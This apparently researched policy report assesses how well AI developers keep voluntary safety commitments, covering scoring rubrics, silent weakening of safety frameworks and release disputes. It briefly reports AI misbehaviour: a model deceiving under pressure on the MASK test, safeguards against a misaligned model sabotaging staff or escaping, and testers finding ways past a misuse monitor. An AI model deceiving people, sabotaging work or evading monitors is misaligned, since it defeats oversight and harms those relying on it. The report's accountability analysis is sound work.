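Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, applied this method to the 2023 White House commitments. Their study, which they describe as the first comprehensive analysis of those commitments, appeared about two years after the first companies signed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the wording of the frameworks themselves. Two recurring indices are broader. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*,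 scored what companies disclose about their models, from training data to how customers use them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices.

| | Sample | Date | Rubric | How companies earn marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 signatories of the White House commitments | Evidence to 31 December 2024 | 30 indicators taken from the text of eight commitments | One point for each indicator that the company's own publications support |
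| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | Published December 2025 | 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries | A percentage on each criterion for what the framework commits the company to do |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | Published December 2025 | 100 indicators | One point for each adequate disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Evidence to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators in six areas | Letter grades for each area, averaged |

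### How a promise becomes a score

The seventh White House commitment included a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse and harmful behaviour. It does not define "empowering", so Wang and colleagues set two requirements. The company must explicitly identify such a team, and its documents must indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two researchers separately scored each company 1 or 0, recording a source and a quotation.

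Only Google and Inflection passed. Both included trust and safety assessments in their preparations for launching a model, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but scored 0 because it gave no clear evidence that the team had any power. Anthropic also scored 0 because it had said that speeding up safety work was a company goal but did not describe its trust and safety team.

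The researchers could not tell whether a 0 meant that the company had no such team, had a powerless one, or had a powerful one that it had never described. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

### What the White House signatories could show

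The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Every company reported what its models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Amazon said that internal and external testers and automated tools had attacked its models to find weaknesses. It did not publish the results, so it received no point for reporting on adversarial testing.

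Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They had promised to store the weights securely, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23%. Its text puts Palantir at zero and its tables put Palantir at 100%, which accounts for the difference.)

A company could keep its security promises in full and still score zero on security, because only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything. The low security score therefore does not show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could safely have disclosed more.

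Some scores are too generous. The commitment on watermarks and other marks of origin had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies whose models produce no sound or images passed automatically. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

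The study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first companies to sign scored higher than later ones, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' businesses already fitted the commitments better. All the evidence also predates SB 53, so it covers reporting under voluntary promises.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

State law now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a framework's wording determines what an attorney general can enforce. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how much the wording commits each company to do. They took their standard from an earlier proposal that combined practices in aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's colleagues on the study, was the lead author of that proposal.

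Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

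Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has identified, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of known ones, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Frameworks typically use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure. For loss of control over a model, the frameworks mostly describe research directions instead of safeguards.

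The gap between the typical company and the industry's best practice is widest in governance. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Unsettled science is a poor reason to leave these arrangements out, because they are already well understood in banks and power stations.

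Many frameworks also leave important decisions open, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Suppose a framework says the developer "may consider" pausing if its biological filters prove too weak. A developer that considers pausing and then releases the model anyway has complied, so a legal duty to follow the framework adds nothing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as tools for outsiders to hold them accountable.

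The percentages depend heavily on the standard. The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own panel did the scoring. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, which sounds much better than 34%. The two assessments took place months apart, and developers updated their frameworks in between, but different graders can give very different grades to similar material. The specific gaps that Stelling and colleagues found are more informative than the totals.

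### What has changed in the two indices

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 test was much harder, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept only nine unchanged. For example, companies used to earn a point for saying that a model was capable of "text generation", and now have to list the capabilities they specifically trained it for. The sample also changed. Seven companies agreed to submit reports, down from 14, and the researchers compiled reports for six more from public sources.

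Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Amazon only two. Because so few indicators stayed the same, the totals cannot show how much of each fall came from greater secrecy and how much from the stricter test.

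IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A high score on the index is weak evidence that a company keeps its safety promises. Wang and colleagues had given IBM 53%, with no points for its promises to have testers attack its models and to protect model weights. Their evidence was older, but the two rubrics also measure different things. Over a third of the index's points are for disclosing what goes into a model, including data, computing power and cost.

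Where the index covers safety tests, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish results but often leave out details an outsider would need to interpret them or repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that disclosure, a reader cannot know whether a model did well because the answers were in its training data.

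The five Frontier Model Forum members in the sample all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. If so, that would help explain why companies still withhold information, because the unravelling theory requires readers to reward each improvement in disclosure, and these companies seem to need only a respectable rank.

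The AI Safety Index is easier to compare over time because the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on military use and on serious incidents. Seven experts, one new to the panel, graded the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
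|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of these four studies, only the summer edition includes evidence from after SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. The reviewers also criticised four leading developers for weakening earlier pledges to pause. This is what one would expect if the laws were making the documents longer but not much more binding, although the index has no comparison group and five months is a short time.

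The grades also reflect things other than safety. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that ban and still keep every promise it has made. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

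### Silence, conduct and writing for the test

All four scoring methods depend on documents, so a company gets no credit for keeping a promise if it publishes no evidence, and it will probably get credit for a procedure it describes convincingly but doesn't follow. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. xAI had answered earlier surveys but ignored the latest one, and its overall grade fell from D to F. The reviewers also had other complaints about xAI, including gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop was due to the unanswered survey.

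Researchers sometimes miss public evidence. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. A study that relied only on a manual search would have recorded some public disclosures as absent.

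Scores can also rise without any change in how a company builds or tests its models. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, while others were useful because they told the public things it had not known. In the 2024 edition, companies released new information on about 17 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for reporting to the index.

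The same responsiveness makes a rubric easy to game. Stelling and colleagues published a score, a reason and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion, and they measured whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A typical company could therefore raise its score from 18% to 54% by copying its peers' best passages, without running any more tests. In California, a large developer would at least take some risk by doing this, because it would then have to follow what it had copied.

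The fall in transparency scores after the 2025 rewrite could reflect Goodhart's law, if companies had learned to satisfy the old indicators and little else. A stricter rubric would also lower scores, even if no company had ever tailored its disclosures to the indicators. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to give companies new questions as difficult as the old ones.

### What evidence of performance would look like

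Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, has developed a form of performance-linked disclosure for model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's specification, for example, prohibits models from ever generating sexual content involving minors. Chan noted in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published such documents at the time.

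Chan proposes that the transparency report should give a test result for every behaviour in the specification or explain why there is none. Broad behaviours should have separate results for their parts, such as scores for not lying and for expressing uncertainty under "be honest and transparent". After release, the developer should regularly publish how often the model behaves as intended in real use. It should also keep a public list of serious violations, stating how severe each one was, how the developer investigated it, and what it changed.

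If developers had to explain why a test was missing, they would find it harder to pass off a bad result as a test they never ran. Chan cites OpenAI's transparency report for its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex as a case where current practice falls short. The report discusses how to keep the model from destroying data but does not clearly test whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should, though the specification covers both.

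The same format would suit a safety framework. For the promise about biological weapons, it would supplement the pre-release scores with later checks on the filters and a record of serious failures. None of the state laws requires this. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to send their specifications to the AI Office, but any duty to document whether models follow them probably covers only behaviour connected with systemic risks.

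Chan acknowledges several difficulties. Outsiders might not be able to verify the figures, and the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean very little. A low score might reflect a hard task more than a lack of effort. The most revealing details, such as how the developer generates its training data, are often commercial secrets, and a list of what the developer monitors could help attackers.

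Reporting of this kind could also lead developers to write vaguer specifications, or to leave out behaviours they expect to be difficult for the model. Chan thinks developers might still work on those behaviours privately and announce them once they succeed. Even so, an outsider would need to compare successive versions of the specification to know whether a score rose because the model improved or because the specification became easier to meet.

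## Tracing revisions: how much change to safety frameworks goes unannounced

A score for a safety framework applies only to the version the researchers read, and developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic published nine numbered versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can pick its own safety plan and change it as needed. Outsiders can't hold a developer to its commitments unless they notice when those commitments change.

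### The Watchtower monitor

The Midas Project campaigns for responsible AI development and runs Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies. The log also includes cases where the group believes a company broke its own policy.

In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its web page for tracking such promises. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still followed the commitments and was working on a fix. The Midas Project could show that the text had changed, but not whether Anthropic's conduct had. A log of this kind also cannot show what share of changes go unannounced, because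 it does not count the announced ones.

### How Zhu counted the changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured the share of framework changes that companies leave unannounced. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one, along with whatever each company wrote about its revisions. Five of the twelve had never issued a new version, so the results cover the other seven: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver.

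For these seven, Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions sentence by sentence. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which the developer committed itself to a practice, whether it used "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version, then for new commitments, and counted 710 commitments in all.

A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what a test result leads to. Replacing "we will" with "we aim to" is material, while rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. For every material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

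| Code | What a reader could learn from the company's account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That this commitment, or a clearly identified group of commitments, changed in this direction | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and quoted both phrases in its change log |
| Partially announced | The subject of the change, but not its direction or substance | Microsoft began discussing improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six, and wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" |
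| Silent | Nothing that identifies the change | OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access for testing. It made outside evaluation discretionary and did not mention this in its twelve-item change log |

In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could be used, or had been used, to accelerate AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Outsiders could have tried to check whether the pace of progress had doubled since 2020–2024, but Google DeepMind can now decide which period to compare with and how much acceleration is substantial.

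The company announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. This wording identifies what changed but hardly suggests a loosening, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced. Zhu's rules treat anything introduced by "e.g." as an illustration, so dropping "2x" might not have counted as material by itself. But the company also dropped the fixed baseline and the words covering what a model could do.

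### Two rates of silence

Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Zhu coded 140 as announced, 134 as partially announced and 118 as silent. The strict standard counts a partial announcement as silence, and the lenient standard does not:

- Strict rate: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 = 64%
- Lenient rate: 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

| Revision | New version published | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
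|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | April 2025 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
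| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. These revisions have no rate and are not included in the totals. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides a document. If a company loosens three related promises and mentions only the general subject, Zhu's method can record three unannounced changes. Zhu repeated the calculation for whole sections, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

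Longer accounts were not clearly more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left 58 of 86 changes partly or wholly unannounced. Google DeepMind had the lowest strict rate with an account of 358 words. Companies that listed more items tended to have lower rates, but this relationship almost disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Eight revisions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

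A redline is a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, and Zhu excluded these from the headline rates, so those rates understate how open Anthropic usually is. As a check, Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, four of which were weakenings, while a reader of Anthropic's written summaries alone would have missed all or part of two. On its policy page, Anthropic had described the update as two minor clarifications and some small edits for style and clarity.

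Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0 of its safety policy, its largest revision. It had rewritten the whole policy, so a redline might have marked nearly every line and been of little help to readers. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

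Companies sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which fixed typos or links. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

### Which changes companies mention

Zhu found 306 material changes across the twelve revisions, not counting new commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted 54 of these as weakenings even though they also strengthened the commitment in another respect. If those 54 are excluded from both totals, the share is 70%.

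Developers also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these additions count as changes too, about 48% of all changes weakened a commitment. Nobody has weighed the new commitments against the old ones, so the frameworks may not have become weaker overall. But when developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened it much more often than they strengthened it.

Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Under the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were therefore about equally likely to omit either kind of change completely, but they were more likely to describe weakenings in vague terms, as Google DeepMind did when it wrote of "sharpened" definitions.

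This evidence is weaker than it looks. Weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but by as little as two percentage points, and OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings. Zhu's statistical test puts the chance of a gap this large arising at random at about 1 in 45, but it treats the changes as independent. Changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement, and Zhu acknowledges elsewhere that this makes such tests overstate precision.

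### How far to trust the coding

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded the changes under written rules, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then examined 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined 249 entries where at least one repeat differed. No other person coded the changes independently.

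These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because Zhu decided that many apparently silent changes had been partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is more robust, though it also depends on a difficult judgement.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but less well about whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. Their agreement with Zhu on that second question was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, and that distinction affects both the strict rate and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings. Still, the two models' strict rates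 for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

All the coders applied rules Zhu wrote, and models from the same family may make the same mistakes. A second human coder would test the results better, and Zhu has published the materials needed to do this. Zhu has no figures for other industries, and banks and hospitals may describe changes to their own policies just as vaguely, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

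### Before and after SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Among revisions that came with an account of the changes, Zhu compared the three completed before that date with the five completed afterwards. The strict rate was 60% before (92 of 153 changes) and 67% after (160 of 239). Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, the share of weakenings fell slightly, from 78% to 72%.

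This comparison cannot show what effect the law had. Only eight revisions have a strict rate, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%, and these are the only two companies in both groups. The comparison also lacks a group of similar developers that the law does not cover. Because SB 53 requires reasons rather than a list of changes, a company could comply fully without lowering its rate.

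The document Anthropic revised may not be the one the law governs. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the Midas Project's own publication, calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and objects that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The compliance framework includes a list of changes, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against the old text.

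### Is this ceremony?

Zhu considers two explanations for the pattern. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found in her study of the Challenger disaster that specialisation kept any one part of the organisation from seeing the whole problem. Similarly, people who write a change log may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences. That would explain why companies announced a third of changes only in general terms, but not why they were vaguer about changes that weakened the frameworks.

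Decoupling would explain the difference, because an organisation that wants to look responsible has reason to advertise new promises and say less about loosened ones. Zhu concludes that the pattern fits decoupling but does not infer intent. The people who write a change log may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

Even without intent, the fit is loose, because Zhu compared texts with other texts, not with conduct. A weaker text can even narrow the gap between rules and conduct. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, a weaker commitment that it was more likely to keep.

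The study gives more direct evidence for a mild form of selective disclosure, in which companies publish the full new text but describe the unfavourable changes vaguely. The findings also count against the hopeful theory that promises made for show eventually become practice, because that requires promises to last long enough for staff and critics to insist on them.

### A duty to list every change

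Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires only a justification for why the framework changed. The EU's Code of Practice requires a change log describing how and why the framework changed, but a general line such as "we sharpened our definitions" might satisfy that requirement.

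Under Zhu's proposal, Google DeepMind would have had to write something like this: "Threshold for accelerating AI research: removed the 2020–2024 baseline and the example of a doubling; now applies only once a model has been used this way. Weakened." Anyone could easily prove that an entry was false or missing by comparing the two versions. Developers could still weaken their promises, but researchers and auditors would know when they had.

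Anthropic already does part of this voluntarily. Besides its redlines, it lists recent policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archive keeps the original wording of safety goals the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

A developer could still meet the duty in form only. Zhu would accept a redline, but a redline can mark hundreds of punctuation changes without showing which edit matters. Even for the short revision that Zhu traced, nothing Anthropic published showed which way two of the five changes went. SB 53 also leaves "material modification" undefined, so a developer might omit a change it considers minor.

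Developers may also give the purpose of a change without its direction. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for automated AI research "to better track the threat model of concern", but didn't state whether models would now reach the threshold earlier or later. A regulator could check such entries itself. The European AI Office receives every new version from the Code's signatories within five business days, so it could already calculate Zhu's rate for each signatory.

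## Case reports: commitments tested by a model release or an incident

Comparing two versions of a framework shows what a developer stopped promising, but not whether it kept its promises while they were in force. Checking that requires comparing a commitment's wording with what the developer did when it fell due. Five such occasions between August 2025 and August 2026 led to public disputes, two over OpenAI and one each over Google, xAI and Anthropic.

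The Midas Project publicised all of these cases except the most recent, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its reading of a commitment needs checking against the company's text where possible.

### OpenAI: a High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the framework calls for strict security, and for protection against misuse before OpenAI releases the model. It also calls for safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These would protect OpenAI if a model its staff use widely tried to sabotage their work or escape.

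OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the company's first launch at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model belonged at that level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests and completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

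OpenAI was quite candid about misuse in the system card. Testers spent 1,375 hours and found six methods that got past one of its monitors on every sample request, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI had much less to report about misalignment. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

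OpenAI added a note explaining why it did not consider such a report necessary. It said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

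The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that proxy tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

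The critics' reading fits the framework's text better, although a lawyer could defend OpenAI's. The phrase that supports OpenAI, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", appears in the column that describes the danger, but the column that lists the required safeguards does not mention autonomy. The framework also includes "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that a model's lack of autonomy belongs in the safeguards report and is not a reason to skip it.

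Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards were required if the model had long-range autonomy, and the company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work.

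OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. Because it could not rule out that the model had High cyber ability, it assumed the model did. It also could not measure long-range autonomy well, but it proceeded as if the model lacked it. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with autonomy, the misalignment safeguards would have been required under any interpretation of its commitments.

Nobody outside OpenAI has ruled on the dispute. SB 53's good-faith exception applies to misleading statements, so it might protect OpenAI's public statements about its compliance without excusing a failure to follow the framework. Still, critics could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the commitment and an account of what it did, including the awkward note.

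### Google: an upgrade or a new model

Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

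The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own transparency report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that for seven days the public used a frontier model whose evaluations Google had not published.

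The timing supports that inference but does not prove it. The test scores are weaker evidence, because the same model can score much higher by spending longer on each problem. ARC-AGI-2 also measures reasoning, not dangerous abilities, though a jump of more than 50 points is hard to describe as anything but a material increase in performance.

If Google did run additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, and the remaining complaint would be that it did not publish the results. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" model, so Google's legal position depends on whether the update was a substantial modification, and at the time Google was the one judging that. Google's second answer also ruled out one innocent explanation for the gap, that it had no results to publish. In the economic models, readers should become more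 suspicious when a company is silent about results they know exist.

### xAI: a numerical limit

Most thresholds in safety frameworks require judgement, but xAI set a numerical one. In August 2025 it published the first complete version of its framework, six months after its own deadline. According to Gallagher, the framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. MASK first establishes what a model treats as true, then pressures it to say something else.

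One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the limit was meant to guard against loss of control, which is arguably a greater danger when a model acts on its own, as coding models do. If the framework contained no exception for coding models, xAI broke it within a week. xAI broke no state law, because SB 53 was not yet in force.

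xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but also describes it as just below the limit, so it is presumably the rate of dishonest answers.) On its face, the release complied with the framework.

A score so close to a limit proves less than it seems to. Suppose the test had 1,000 questions. The standard error of a 49% score would be

√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

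so the model's true rate on questions of this kind could easily be anywhere from 46% to 52%. A developer would need about 9,600 questions to be reasonably confident that a model scoring 49% was really below 50%. Chance could not explain a score of 71.9%, which is more than 20 points over the limit.

A narrow pass is even weaker evidence if the developer tested several versions of the model. A model that lies 51% of the time has about a one in ten chance of lying on 49% or less of 1,000 questions. If a developer tests five such versions on separate sets of questions and releases the best, the chance that at least one passes is a little over 40%. There is no evidence that xAI did this. A reader could rule it out only if xAI published how many versions it had tested and how it chose the one it released.

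Readers also cannot tell from a 49% score whether xAI made the model more honest in general or only on this test. A model that lies in almost half of such cases is hardly safer than one that lies in slightly more than half, so complying with the limit would do little to reduce the risk of losing control. The numerical limit made the 2025 breach easy to see, which vague wording would not have done, but it was a poor measure of safety.

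### Anthropic: a voluntary policy and a legal one

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. SB 53 could have made that promise enforceable, but Anthropic designated its separate Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that meets the law's requirements. Anthropic called the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy", which describes what the company considers best practice even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

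In the same statement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon such commitments as competition intensified. In February 2026, the company openly dropped its promise to pause. It could have removed the promise from its voluntary policy without giving a reason, because SB 53's duty to justify material changes applies only to the framework that the law requires.

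Gallagher accuses Anthropic of treating the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments. She argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had complied with its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy. The strongest argument for Anthropic is that a company that risks a penalty for every sentence will write fewer and vaguer ones, and a separate voluntary policy lets it state more ambitious goals. The pause commitment was one of those goals, but it lasted less than two months after the law took effect.

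Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for abandoning the pause. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe the company made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also blamed competition, telling *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while others were "blazing ahead".

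Karnofsky was defending a decision to loosen the policy, so his account is not neutral. Still, it is unusual for an insider to say, as he did, that a threshold with burdensome consequences puts pressure on the people who measure it, as Campbell's law predicts. OpenAI had a similar incentive with GPT-5.3-Codex, because finding long-range autonomy would have obliged it to add safeguards. Neither case contains evidence that the incentive changed a test result.

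On 28 May 2026, OpenAI separated its legal and voluntary documents. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and introduced a second document for regulators (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designates this document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice.

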